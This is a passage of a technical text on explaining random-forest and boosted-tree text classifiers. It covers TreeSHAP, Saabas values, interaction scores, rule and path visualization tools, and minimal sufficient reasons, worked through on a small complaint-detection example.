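The formula runs over 16 sets of known words when there are four features, but with 1,686 word features the number of sets has 508 digits. In the 2018 paper, Lundberg and colleagues report that the direct calculation takes O(TL2ᴹ) time, so it grows in proportion to the number of trees T, the number of leaves per tree L, and 2ᴹ, where M is the number of features. Their TreeSHAP algorithm computes the same values in O(TLD²) time, where D is the maximum depth of a tree.

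The first reduction in computation comes from treating each leaf separately. For a given set of known words, the weight that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each word on its path. If the word is unknown, the factor is z, the share of training messages that took this branch. If the word is known, the factor is o, which is 1 if the document takes this branch and 0 otherwise. Words not on the path don't affect the weight, so at most D words need to be considered instead of M.

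A path with 20 different words still has more than a million sets. The weight in Shapley's formula depends only on how many words are in the set, so TreeSHAP keeps one running total for each size instead of listing the sets. When the algorithm goes down one level, it multiplies each total by z and leaves the result at the same size, for the case in which the new word is unknown. It also multiplies each total by o and moves the result up one size, for the case in which the word is known. The totals also include the Shapley weights. There are at most D + 1 totals, so each step takes about D operations.

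At the leaf, the algorithm takes each word on the path in turn and reverses the step that added it, which leaves the totals for the other words. It then adds

(o − z) × (sum of the remaining totals) × (value of the leaf)

to the word's score. Each reversal takes about D operations and there are up to D words, which makes D² operations per leaf and TLD² for the ensemble. If a path tests a word twice, the algorithm reverses the earlier step before adding the new one.

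The score of "good" in tree 1 is the sum of the amounts added at each leaf. At the leaf with value 0.9, "good" has o = 1 and z = 0.5. The other word, "not", is unknown in half of the orders (factor 0.5) and known in the other half (factor 1), so the remaining total is 0.75. The leaf adds 0.5 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.3375. At the leaf for "good" without "not", the factor is 0 when "not" is known, so the total is 0.25 and the leaf adds 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.0125. At the leaf for messages without "good", o is 0, and the leaf adds −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3. The sum is 0.05, as before.

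Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained one prediction by an XGBoost model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Trees trained on text are often deeper, and the upper bound on the work per leaf is nine times as high at depth 30 as at depth 10.

TreeSHAP covers averaged or summed tree outputs, but not every further calculation on them. *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues), a later version of the 2019 paper, notes that there is no simple way to adjust Shapley values exactly when a non-linear step follows the trees. Majority voting is such a step, and computing exact scores for the winning class is a hard problem.

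### Faster and more accurate arithmetic

The scores are exact mathematically, but computers round their numbers. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) replaces the running totals with an integral. Suppose each of the other words is known with probability p. A word's Shapley value is its average effect at a given p, averaged over all values of p from 0 to 1. For "good" in tree 1, the effect at a given p is −0.05 × (1 − p) + 0.15 × p, and its average over p is 0.05.

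The algorithm evaluates the integral at eight fixed points. In exact arithmetic, this gives the correct result for any path with up to 16 different features. For longer paths, Wettenstein and colleagues found that the remaining error was smaller than the rounding error of the 32-bit numbers the program returns. They also report that the method is more numerically stable than TreeSHAP. On 12 XGBoost models, it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast on an ordinary processor. They have merged it into XGBoost as a replacement for TreeSHAP, for the release after version 3.2.0, and the widely used `shap` package calls the same code for XGBoost models.

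Faster methods have sometimes been less accurate. Wettenstein and colleagues say that Linear TreeSHAP, a 2022 variant, is numerically unstable, and *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) describes an early version of it that was even less stable.

Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues (2026), in *QuadraSHAP*, let the user set a maximum error and work out in advance how many points the integral needs. On a survival-analysis problem with 396,065 features, a maximum error of one millionth reduced the time per explanation from about five minutes to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee doesn't cover rounding or the error from using a limited sample of background data. It also assumes that the user has already chosen a definition of f(S), and no numerical method can determine whether that definition suits the question.

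### Tests on tweets and on people

Lundberg and colleagues compared the scores on tweets about airlines. They trained an XGBoost model with 50 trees of depth up to 30 on 11,712 tweets, with 1,686 word features and sentiment labels from −1 to 1. For each of 2,928 test tweets, they used five methods to choose the feature that had lowered the predicted sentiment most. They then replaced that feature's value with its value in a random training tweet and measured how much the prediction rose. Summed over the test tweets, the rise was largest for the features chosen using Shapley values, ahead of Saabas values and three measures of importance for the model as a whole. Each of those three measures gives the same word for every tweet. For two of them the word was "thank", which the researchers could replace only in tweets where it was missing, and for the third, which counts splits, it was "to".

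The result favours Shapley values, but the test resembles their definition, which involves making features unknown, and random replacement is one way to do that. Most words are rare, so a random replacement usually deletes a word that is present and leaves a missing word missing. The test also checks only the most negative feature. For "Not good, thanks", both methods would choose "thanks", so their disagreement over "good" would not count.

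The 2018 paper also reports a study in which 34 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, divided the credit themselves. The task required no knowledge of machine learning. Participants saw the tree of model A, were told that a fever and a cough had raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and divided the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the Shapley values. Fewer people gave more to fever, the first test in the tree, and fewer still gave more to cough, as the Saabas values do.

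In a second study for the 2019 paper, Lundberg and colleagues asked 33 people to explain three cases for each of four small models. In one model, fever and cough raised a "sickness score" only slightly on their own but strongly together. In another, either symptom was enough for the large increase. A third gave the large increase only when exactly one symptom was present, and the fourth added the two symptoms' effects. The Shapley values matched the participants' consensus in all 12 cases, while the Saabas values differed from it in several of the non-linear cases.

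Both studies show that people find an equal split fair when two features contribute equally. That is a reason to prefer Shapley values for dividing credit, but it is weak evidence for explanations of text, where a tree may test 20 words, most of them absent from the document.

### When the two methods agree

Saabas values are calculated in the same way as Shapley values, but for only one order of the words, the order in which the tree tests them. Averaging Saabas values over many trees with different orders should therefore bring them closer to Shapley values. Suppose "good" and "not" occur independently, each in half of the messages, and a second tree computes the same function as tree 1 but tests "not" first. On its path, the value goes from 0.55 to 0.75 and then to 0.9, so "not" gets +0.2 and "good" gets +0.15. Averaged over the two trees, the Saabas values are +0.05 for "good" and +0.3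 for "not", which equal the Shapley values of tree 1.

Lundberg and colleagues prove that Saabas values converge to Shapley values as the number of trees goes to infinity, if every feature has two values and the trees are fully grown with tests chosen entirely at random. Each path in such trees contains every feature in a random order, and infinitely many trees cover all orders equally.

Real forests for text are far from these conditions. The fully grown trees in the theorem would test all 5,000 words of a vocabulary on every path, but actual trees stop after a few dozen. Each split also uses the best of the available words, which favours some orders over others. In an experiment on kidney disease, however, Saabas values came closer to Shapley values as the number of trees increased. The random choice of features at each split probably helps, but it does not guarantee that the two values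 will be close for a single word in a single message.

### What to put in place of an unknown word

The Shapley values above rest on node shares, usually called the path-dependent method. The main alternative, the interventional method, keeps the known words of the message and takes all the other features from a background document. The program repeats this for many background documents and averages the outputs. Mohammadi and colleagues contrast this with a conditional average, which uses only cases that resemble the document in its known features:

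conditional: f(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

interventional: f(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]

In both formulas, x_S stands for the document's known features and E for an average over the data. The interventional method draws the remaining features independently of the known ones.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the methods give different scores whenever features are correlated. Suppose "not" occurs in half of the messages with "good" but in only 30% of those without it, and so in 40% of all messages. If only "good" is known, node shares still give tree 1 a value of 0.5, because half of the messages at that node contain "not". The interventional method draws "not" from all messages and gets 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. The score of "good" in this tree is therefore +0.01 instead of +0.05.

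The more serious objection to node shares is that the score depends on how the tree is built as well as on what it computes. Wettenstein and colleagues acknowledge that the path-dependent method can explain equivalent trees differently. For example, tree 1 can be rebuilt with "not" at the root and still give every message the same value as before. Of the messages with "not", 62.5% contain "good", so the value when only "not" is known becomes 0.625 × 0.9 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 0.788 instead of 0.75. When only "good" is known, the value becomes 0.42. The score of "good" therefore changes from positive to −0.009. The interventional method gives +0.01 for both trees.

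This doesn't contradict the proof of consistency, because the proof compares models by their values of f(S), and two trees with identical predictions can have different values of f(S) under node shares.

The interventional method also has drawbacks. Its computation grows with the number of background documents, and Lundberg and colleagues used 200 in their experiments. The mixed documents may also be ones that nobody would write. The 2019 paper gives the medical example of a patient with anaemia whose red blood cell measurement is normal. Filling in likely values can avoid such cases, but according to the paper, this encourages methods to credit correlated features. The same problem affects words that tend to occur together.

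The developers of the path-dependent method have changed how they describe it. In the 2018 and 2019 papers, they present the walk through the tree as an estimate of the conditional average. In the later version, they present it as an approximation to the interventional average and adopt a causal definition that they consider better motivated. According to Wettenstein and colleagues, node shares remain the most widely used choice because they are fast and need no extra data.

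The interventional method is better for explaining what the forest computes, because two forests that agree on every document should get the same explanation. Its scores still depend on the background documents. A company that used only complaints as its background would get different scores from one that used all its mail, so a published score should come with both the method and the background data.

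### Words that matter but score zero

A more basic objection is that Shapley values can misrepresent relevance even when they are computed exactly. Suppose a tree gives 0.55 to messages that contain "order". It gives the rest 0.45 if they contain "thanks" and 0.85 if they don't. Each test splits the messages evenly, and the two words occur independently, so node shares and background documents give the same scores. The base is 0.6.

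The message "Thanks for my order" gets 0.55 and the label complaint. The tree tests only "order" to reach this result, so deleting "thanks" changes nothing. Deleting "order" lowers the value to 0.45 and changes the label. Yet the Shapley value of "order" is zero, because the word lowers the expected output by 0.05 if it comes first and raises it by 0.05 if it comes after "thanks". "Thanks" therefore receives the entire difference from the base, −0.05.

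*The Explanation Game* (2025) constructs decision trees in a similar way. It sets the values of leaves that the case being explained never reaches so that the two features that influence the prediction get scores of zero and two that don't get nonzero scores. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) extends the criticism to models that predict continuous quantities, including some whose output changes only gradually with the input.

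The Saabas value at least credits the right word in this example. It is −0.05 for "order" and zero for "thanks", since a word that the path doesn't test gets no credit. But the value for "order" has the wrong sign, because deleting the word makes a complaint less likely.

These examples show that a score of zero does not prove a word is unnecessary. Because they are artificial, they don't show how often trained forests behave this way. Finding which words are enough to determine a prediction requires a different calculation.

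Scores also depend on how the developers define the features. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) shows that grouping the values of a feature such as age into ranges can change its rank, and that someone could choose the ranges to make a feature look less important. Developers of text classifiers make a similar choice when they decide whether "refund", "refunds" and "refunded" share one column or have one each. If the words have separate columns, none may rank high even if the forest relies heavily on the three words together.

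### Words that act together

Giving each word a single score also hides whether the word acted alone. The standard example is exclusive or (XOR), where the output is 1 if exactly one of two features is present and 0 otherwise. In *Random forest interpretation* (2016), Saabas shows how his method fails on XOR. When all four combinations of the features are equally common, the value is 0.5 at the root, stays at 0.5 after the first test, and changes to 0 or 1 only after the second. The method therefore assigns the entire contribution to the second feature and none to the first, although neither feature predicts the output alone.

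Saabas's remedy is to credit each change in the prediction to all the features tested so far on the path. For "Not good, thanks", these joint contributions are +0.133 for "good" with "not", +0.050 for the absence of "refund" with "not", −0.017 for "good" alone, −0.030 for the absence of "refund" alone, and −0.110 for "thanks". The first number shows that the forest responded to the combination of "good" and "not". In an example with house prices, Saabas compared two groups of houses whose average predictions differed by 4.05. The number of rooms together with a demographic measure accounted for 2.03 of this difference, and the number of rooms alone for only 0.69.

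Joint contributions still depend on the order of the tests. If a path tests 20 different words, the last change is credited to all 20 together, which is hardly easier to read than the path itself.

Shapley values divide the credit for XOR equally, at 0.25 each if the output is 1. But two features that each add 0.25 independently get the same scores. SHAP interaction values, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced in the 2018 paper, separate the two cases. For two features i and j, they start from the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't explain:

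∇ᵢⱼ(S) = f(S ∪ {i, j}) − f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S ∪ {j}) + f(S)

They average this quantity over the sets of other known features, with weights similar to those in Shapley's formula, and give half of the result to each feature. A feature's main effect is its Shapley value minus its interactions. For XOR, ∇ is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.5, so each feature has an interaction of 0.25 and a main effect of zero.

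In tree 1, ∇ for "good" and "not" is 0.9 − 0.5 − 0.75 + 0.55 = 0.2. Each word gets half of this, which adds +0.033 to its score in the forest. The Shapley value of "good", +0.017, is the sum of a main effect of −0.017 and an interaction of +0.033 with "not". The word slightly favours a contented customer by itself, but favours a complaint when it appears with "not". This breakdown explains the disagreement over the word's sign and is more informative than either score alone.

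Interaction scores make the explanation much longer. With 1,686 features there are about 1.4 million pairs, although most have no interaction because the two words never share a path. TreeSHAP also takes up to M times as long to compute interactions as single scores. Quadrature-TreeSHAP speeds up the calculation for pairs by a factor of 3.8 to 58 on an ordinary processor. It can also handle larger groups, but the number of groups grows quickly with their size.

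*Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025) instead splits the whole model into a sum of functions of single features and of feature combinations, and estimates these functions from a sample of data. The paper presents this as an advantage over TreeSHAP because each estimate corresponds to a well-defined theoretical quantity.

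## Drawing the paths of hundreds of trees

In a forest of 500 trees whose paths have 30 steps each, one document passes through 500 × 30 = 15,000 conditions. At one condition per second, reading them would take more than four hours. Contribution scores are far shorter, but they don't show how much the trees disagreed. Visual displays can keep more of this information, though each also leaves something out.

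All 500 paths belong to the same document, so every path that tests for "refund" gets the same result. A program can merge the conditions into one line per word and show how many paths test that word. If the features are counts or tf-idf values, the thresholds differ between trees, but the program can combine them into a single range for each word. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, the merged list could run to thousands of lines. The list also doesn't show which words were tested on the same path. For "Not good, thanks", it would include "good" and "not", but not the fact that tree 1 tested one after the other.

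### The dissenting tree

Another way to shorten the record is to show only the trees that voted for the winning class. For "Not good, thanks", these are trees 1 and 2, which give 0.9 and 0.6. The reader would learn that the message contains "good" and "not" and lacks "refund", and that the two trees average 0.75. The display would omit tree 3, which gives 0.2 because of "thanks", so the reader would not see that the forest's value is 0.567, close to the point where the label changes.

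The result is worse when the vote and the average disagree. For "Thanks, but it does not work", trees 1 and 2 vote for a complaint, but a forest that averages the values labels the message as no complaint. Showing only the majority's paths would then give two reasons for a complaint under the opposite label. Showing only the trees that agree with the label would leave just tree 3 and hide that most trees vote for a complaint. A display that omits paths should at least give the number of trees on each side and the average over all trees.

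### Colouring the words

The simplest display colours the words of the document by their scores. The Python library eli5 can do this for forests, using Saabas values. A table beside the text gives the sum of the coloured words' scores, the base value, and the scores of features that don't appear in the text. For "Not good, thanks", the table would show a base value of 0.540, +0.057 for the coloured words and −0.030 for the missing "refund". A bar chart could break down the +0.057 by word.

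This display uses only the scores, so it can't recover information lost in computing them. For example, the highlighted text could look identical for a forest in which all 500 trees give 0.567 and one in which 284 trees give 1 and 216 give 0, because their averages are almost the same.

Highlighting can also look sensible but be wrong. In the tutorial for eli5's *TextExplainer*, the developers ask whether an explanation might be a "nice-looking lie" and check by deleting the highlighted words. Their example is a message about kidney stones from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of posts to online discussion groups. The classifier gave the medical group a probability of 0.995. After they deleted "recall", "kidney", "stones", "medication", "pain" and "tech", this fell to 0.376, and a group on Christianity came first with 0.414.

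The classifier was a support vector machine using 100 compressed features, but the check also works for a forest. It shows that the six words matter together but doesn't show that each word's score is right. A stricter version would also delete six words that were not highlighted, to see how much removing any six words lowers the probability.

TextExplainer is meant for models that eli5 can't inspect directly. It makes 5,000 copies of the text with random words removed, records the model's predictions for them, and trains a simpler surrogate model to imitate those predictions. It then measures how often the two models predict the same class on further copies, giving more weight to copies close to the original. In the kidney-stone example, this weighted agreement was 98.6%.

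The developers also show where the measure fails. Agreement fell to 79%, a clear warning, for an artificial classifier that depended partly on whether the text had an odd or even number of characters. But it was still 92% for a classifier that used fragments of four or five characters, even though the surrogate treated whole words as the features. The altered copies had whole words removed, so they gave little evidence about fragments. A forest that uses words doesn't need a surrogate, because a program can read its paths.

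### Maps of paths

*iForest* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to draw the paths themselves, represents each path of one case as a circle on a flat map, with similar paths close together. The user draws a loop around a group of circles, and the program shows the range of values that the selected paths allow for each feature, with a line marking the case's own value. Another view shows these ranges level by level, from root to leaves. The display includes dissenting trees, but it summarises each group of paths by its ranges, so it can be hard to see which conditions belonged to the same path.

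Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the system on 891 Titanic passengers with six features and 1,000 bank accounts with nine. Ten people from a university and an industrial research lab used it for ten tasks. *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020) points out that these participants were students and research scientists, not the people who would have to act on the predictions. It also criticises t-SNE, the method that draws the maps, because it can place cases of different classes and levels of confidence side by side.

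In *Random Forest Similarity Maps*, Mazumdar, Popolin Neto and Paulovich (2021) object that iForest shows one case's paths without the rest of the forest. Their system, RFMap, draws every rule in the forest as a small pie chart of its class probabilities and highlights the ones that apply to the chosen case. Larger charts stand for rules that cover more of the training cases in their class. RFMap places two rules close together if they cover mostly the same cases, whatever features they test.

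One example is a forest of ten trees, with 184 rules, that classifies breast tumours. It labelled one patient's malignant tumour as benign. Eight of the ten paths came from a large cluster of benign rules, and the other two correctly predicted a malignant one. A user might easily have dismissed those two rules because they covered only 0.6% and 5% of the training cases in their class. In a study with 15 participants, mostly graduate students and machine-learning practitioners, between 86% and 100% answered each task correctly.

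*VisRuler* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2021) combines paths from random forests and boosted trees on one map. It describes each path by the lowest and highest value it allows for every feature, and places paths with similar ranges together. When the user selects some paths, a second view draws their ranges side by side with the values of the case being explained. The examples use data on 1,000 loan applications and on happiness in 156 countries. Twelve researchers answered five multiple-choice questions about the happiness data, and between nine and twelve of them got each question right. The answer key came from the designers' own analysis, so the study tested whether users could reach the same conclusions as the designers.

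None of these three systems was tested on text. VisRuler describes a path with two numbers per feature, so the 12 numbers it uses for the six happiness features would grow to 10,000 for a vocabulary of 5,000 words. Nearly all of those numbers would only record that the path doesn't test a particular word. RFMap's map would carry over to text more easily because it compares rules by the documents they cover, but its view of feature values would not, because it draws one axis per feature.

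### A matrix of rules

A matrix avoids the distortions of a map by giving each rule a row and each feature a column. This is the company's whole forest in that form, with blank cells for words that a rule doesn't test:

| Tree | "good" | "not" | "refund" | "thanks" | Value | Share of training messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | | | | 0.6 | 50% |
| 1 | yes | yes | | | 0.9 | 25% |
| 1 | yes | no | | | 0.1 | 25% |
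| 2 | | | yes | | 0.9 | 20% |
| 2 | | yes | no | | 0.6 | 40% |
| 2 | | no | no | | 0.3 | 40% |
| 3 | | | | yes | 0.2 | 40% |
| 3 | | | | no | 0.75 | 60% |

"Not good, thanks" follows the second, fifth and seventh rows, and the disagreement between them is easy to see. The matrix keeps every condition and drops only their order, which doesn't affect the prediction. Its weakness is size, since the matrix for a large forest has tens of thousands of rows.

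*RuleExplorer* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) shows at most 80 rules at a time. Li and colleagues presented the system in November 2025 at IEEE VIS, a visualization conference. Choosing the 80 rules that together best reproduce the forest's predictions would favour common rules and tend to drop rare ones, which may reveal errors in the data or the model.

RuleExplorer therefore gives each rule an anomaly score. It trains a logistic regression to predict a rule's class from its conditions, and the score is 1 − p, where p is the probability the regression assigns to the rule's actual class. A rule that approves a loan gets a high score if most rules with similar conditions reject it. The program then searches for a set of rules that reproduces the forest's labels on the training data and has high anomaly scores. It weights the scores as heavily as it can while losing no more than 1% of fidelity,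 the share of cases in which the selected rules and the full model agree.

The program assigns each of the other rules to the most similar rule on display. A user can select a row to zoom in on the rules assigned to it, and the program then chooses which rules from that group to display.

Li and colleagues tested the selection on six standard datasets, with random forests and boosted trees that had between 2,126 and 52,455 rules. On new cases, the 80 rules agreed with the full model 83.5% to 97.4% of the time, so at the low end the first screen gives a different answer from the model in about one case out of six. No competing method did better in any of the 12 comparisons, although one tied.

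In a case study, a bank account manager and a data scientist examined a forest of 200 trees, with 7,085 rules, that decides on credit card applications. The rule with the highest anomaly score approved young, single, unemployed applicants. It covered only one person, an 18-year-old with ten years of work experience, whose label the manager considered wrong. The next rule seemed to approve people for things like having a driver's licence, but most of the applicants it covered also had some income and no earlier defaults. The manager and the data scientist attributed two of the 20 most anomalous rules to wrong labels and 16 to accidental associations like this one.

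After the experts corrected the labels and added training examples, accuracy rose from 83.6% to 88.6%. These figures need some caution because about two thirds of the 500 test cases were synthetic. The manager who corrected the training labels had also helped to label the test cases, so part of the gain may reflect closer agreement with his judgement.

In a second case study, a stock trader used the display to revise a model with 81,000 rules, and its accuracy rose from 56.3% to 59.2%. Six experts, including these three, praised the system in interviews, but Li and colleagues have not yet compared it with other displays in a user study.

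RuleExplorer was not tested on text either. A matrix of 80 rules by 5,000 words has 400,000 cells, and with 30 conditions per rule, only 2,400 of them (0.6%) would be filled. RuleExplorer puts the most frequently used features on the first page, which works well if a few features determine most predictions. In a forest trained on text, many of the words that decide a particular prediction would be on later pages.

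### Grouping similar trees

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, group whole trees instead of rules. This requires a measure of how much two trees differ. For each rule in the first tree, they find the closest rule in the second tree that predicts the same class, and then average these distances:

d(T₁, T₂) = average over rules r in T₁ of the smallest d(r, r′) among rules r′ in T₂ with the same class

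d(r, r′) = (1/F) × Σ over features of [ 1 − (length of the overlap) / (length of the longer range) ]

Here F is the number of features, and the ranges are the values that each rule allows for a feature. If the second tree has no rule for the class, the distance for that rule is 1. The order of the tests does not affect the distance, so two trees with the same rules have a distance of zero even if their roots test different features.

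In the company's forest, a word's value runs from 0 to 1 and the threshold is 0.5. A word adds 0 to the distance between two rules if both treat it the same way, 0.5 if only one tests it, and 1 if one requires the word and the other requires its absence. Tree 1's rule for "good" and "not" and tree 2's rule for "not" without "refund" agree on "not", but only one rule tests each of "good" and "refund". The distance between the rules is therefore (0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.25. Averaged over all the rules, trees 1 and 2 are also 0.25 apart, while tree 3 is between 0.31 and 0.33 from either, depending on which tree the comparison starts from. Grouping the trees into two clusters would put trees 1 and 2 together and leave tree 3 by itself, so its disagreement with the others would stay visible.

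Two drawings summarise each cluster. The Feature Plot has one row for each level of the trees, divided into coloured blocks that show how often the trees test each feature at that level. It does not show the thresholds or which test follows which. The Rule Plot starts from the most central tree in the cluster and gives each of its rules a column. The program assigns every other rule in the cluster to the closest column of the same class. It then shades the feature ranges that the rules allow, darker where more of them overlap. This blends the individual rules together, but the user can still open each tree in full.

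Sondag and colleagues demonstrated the system on a dataset of glass fragments with nine features and six classes. In two of the clusters, every tree tested barium first, while the trees in a third tested various elements first and had more complicated rules. A single ranking of features would not have shown this difference.

The user study had two participants, both experts who regularly work with machine learning. They easily found the most important features and the most frequently misclassified class. When they had to explain why the forest confused two classes, they found several factors but weren't sure they had enough information. One also couldn't judge how well the clusters represented the forest. On a standard usability questionnaire, where the average score is 68, they gave the system 70 and 82.5. With only two participants, these scores are weak evidence that the system is usable.

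The system is poorly suited to text, and Sondag and colleagues did not test it on any. It gives each feature its own shade, which they acknowledge limits the number of features. Its distance measure would also give odd results. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, two rules that each test 30 words, with none in common, would be 60 × 0.5 / 5,000 = 0.006 apart. Two rules that test the same 30 words but require the opposite answer for each would also be 0.006 apart. In a forest for twenty news topics, a missing topic would count as 1, over 160 times as much as either of these differences.

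### One tree or a short list instead of the forest

A more drastic solution is to replace the forest with something small enough to read, such as its most central tree. By the distance above, trees 1 and 2 tie for most central. Both would label "Thanks, but it does not work" a complaint, contrary to the forest's average, and neither would include the word "thanks".

A single tree can also be much less accurate than an ensemble. In *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025) predicted household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. They measured accuracy on people outside the training data using R², the share of the variation in income that a model accounts for. A single tree with four rules reached 0.28, while a boosted ensemble of 500 trees reached 0.55 but had 32,000 rules.

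A list of ten rules from the ensemble came much closer, reaching 0.50. The method used to select them treats every node of every tree as the possible end of a rule, so it can, for example, keep only the first two tests of a path. It adds up the weighted predictions of the selected rules. An optimization program looks for the rules and weights with the smallest squared error, subject to a limit on the number of rules or on their total length. Older methods such as RuleFit (2008) and Node Harvest (2010) also select and weight rules, but they can't shorten them.

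The ten rules are a good summary of what predicts income, but not necessarily of what the ensemble does, because Liu and colleagues fit them to people's actual incomes. RuleExplorer instead selects rules to match the model's predictions. Two models with a similar R² can still disagree about a particular person. In Li and colleagues' comparison, 80 rules from Node Harvest agreed in only 51.8% of cases with a forest that sorted wines into two quality classes.

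Short lists would probably lose more on text than on survey data. Suppose ten rules test three different words each, and each word occurs independently in 5% of documents. Then 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of documents contain none of the 30 words, and the list must give all of them the same prediction. CHIRPS and LionForests avoid this problem by building a separate rule for each document.

Single trees are also unstable. *Beyond Point Prediction* (Mairhöfer, Szymczak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with artificial representative trees, built from splits that occur in a forest. The program first builds every possible tree with one split and keeps the one with the smallest average distance to the forest's trees. It then adds one split at a time in the same way until the average distance stops falling. The user can base the distance on the trees' predictions or on the features they test.

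Mairhöfer and colleagues add a measure of uncertainty to each leaf. They set aside some cases during training, send them through the finished tree, and record how far the true values in each leaf differ from its prediction. The spread of these errors gives a range for new cases and the probability that a value exceeds a chosen threshold. A 95% range with both a lower and an upper limit requires at least 39 of these cases in each leaf.

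Mairhöfer and colleagues compared their representative trees with ordinary decision trees on simulated data, 21 benchmark datasets and a health survey, all with numerical outcomes and none with text. The features used in the representative trees stayed much more consistent when the training data changed. Ordinary trees predicted slightly better and gave narrower ranges for the true value. The ranges show how far the small tree's prediction may be from the true value, not from the forest's prediction, because the method uses the forest only to build the tree.

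## Finding which conditions on the paths are needed

A representative tree or a short list of rules replaces the forest with a simpler model. One can also keep the forest and shorten the explanation of a single prediction by dropping every condition that the label doesn't depend on. For "Not good, thanks", the three paths mention four words, but two of those words are enough to guarantee the label. Finding such conditions takes a fraction of a second for one tree. For forests, no known method solves every case in reasonable time, although programs often succeed on forests of moderate size.

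### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

A sufficient reason is what Zhang and colleagues call a valid explanation: a set of feature values that fixes the prediction whatever the other features are. A contrastive reason is a set of features that one can change, leaving everything else as it is, so that the class changes. For a document x and a model M that outputs a class, a set of features C is contrastive when

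M(z on C, x elsewhere) ≠ M(x) for at least one row z

Either kind of reason is minimal if nothing can be dropped from it. A document can have several minimal reasons of different sizes, so a minimal reason isn't always the smallest one.

These definitions concern the class, not the probability. Tree 1 gives "Not good, thanks" a value of 0.9 because the message contains "good" and "not". Without "good", the value would be 0.6, and the message would still be classified as a complaint. The condition on "good" is therefore redundant for the class, although it is necessary for the value.

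In the company's forest, which conditions are needed depends on how the trees are combined. Under majority voting, "not" alone is a sufficient reason. Any message with "not" gets 0.6 or 0.9 from each of trees 1 and 2, so two of the three trees always vote for a complaint. Deleting "not" turns all three votes against a complaint, so every sufficient reason must include the word.

When the trees' outputs are averaged, "not" alone isn't enough to guarantee the label. "Thanks, but it does not work" contains "not" but averages only 0.467. If the text also contains "good", tree 1 gives 0.9, tree 2 at least 0.6 and tree 3 at least 0.2, so the average is at least 0.567. Deleting either word changes the label, so "not" and "good" together are the only minimal sufficient reason.

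"Thanks" doesn't appear in this reason, although it has the second-largest contribution score. It counts against a complaint, and a sufficient reason lists only what guarantees the label. Someone who reads only this reason won't learn that the message also contained evidence for the other class.

"Thanks for nothing", which the forest labels as no complaint, has more than one minimal reason of each kind. These are the reasons for both messages under averaging:

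| Message | Minimal sufficient reasons | Minimal contrastive reasons |
|---|---|---|
| "Not good, thanks" | "not" and "good" | delete "not" |
| | | delete "good" |
| "Thanks for nothing" | "thanks", no "refund", no "not" | delete "thanks" |
| | "thanks", no "refund", no "good" | add "refund" |
| | | add both "not" and "good" |

The two columns determine each other. A sufficient reason must block every possible change of class, so it contains at least one feature from each contrastive reason. The minimal sets that do this are exactly the minimal sufficient reasons. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) use this relationship to find all the sufficient reasons on a path.

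The last row also shows a limit of testing one word at a time. Adding only "not" to "Thanks for nothing" gives an average of 0.467, and adding only "good" gives 0.2, so neither word changes the label by itself. Adding both words raises the average to 0.567.

### Trimming the path through one tree

Izza and colleagues take one of their examples from a published decision tree for tic-tac-toe boards, trained by a program designed to make trees as small and accurate as possible. One path tests five squares. Boards that follow it have an x in the top right and bottom right, but none in the centre, top left or bottom left. The tree assigns these boards to class 1.

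Only three leaves of the tree belong to class 0:

| Conditions for reaching class 0 | Squares where this board differs |
|---|---|
| no x in the centre, top left or bottom right | bottom right |
| x in the bottom right, but none in the centre, top left, bottom left or top right | top right |
| x in the top left, but none in the centre, bottom left or top right | top left, top right |

If the bottom-right and top-right squares both contain an x, the board can't reach any of these leaves, so the other three conditions, 60% of the path, are redundant.

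A simple algorithm finds which conditions are needed without listing the paths. It frees the features on the path one at a time, allowing each to take any value. Wherever the tree tests a free feature, the algorithm follows both branches. If it reaches a leaf of another class, it fixes the feature it just freed. Otherwise it leaves that feature free.

On the tic-tac-toe path, freeing the centre leads only to class 1, so the centre stays free, as does the top left. Freeing the bottom right opens a route to a leaf of class 0, so that condition must stay. The bottom left can be freed, but the top right can't. The conditions on the bottom right and top right therefore make up the two-square reason.

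Each check goes through the tree at most once, so the time for one path is at most proportional to the number of nodes times the number of features. The result is always minimal, but the order in which the program frees the features can affect which minimal reason it finds.

The IBM system for text rules drops a condition if the branch not taken leads straight to a leaf of the same category, so it would shorten this path less. It would remove the conditions on the centre and bottom-left squares but keep the one on the top-left square, because the other branch there leads to more tests. Some of those tests end in class 0, but this board could reach class 0 there only if the top-right square had no x.

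For numerical features, Izza and colleagues keep the range the path allows instead of the document's exact value. If a path requires a tf-idf value of at most 0.3 for "refund" and the document has 0.2, the reason contains "at most 0.3". The reason then covers more documents than it would with "exactly 0.2" and still guarantees the class.

They also restrict the reason to features on the path. Without this restriction, a program can return a sufficient reason made of features that the tree never tested for the document being explained. Such a reason would be true of the tree's function but would explain little about the path.

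### Paths of any length

A path can be arbitrarily longer than a sufficient reason. Izza and colleagues prove this with a function that is 1 if at least one of m features is present. For the company, this could be a tree that labels a message a complaint if it contains any of 20 words, such as "refund", "broken" or "late".

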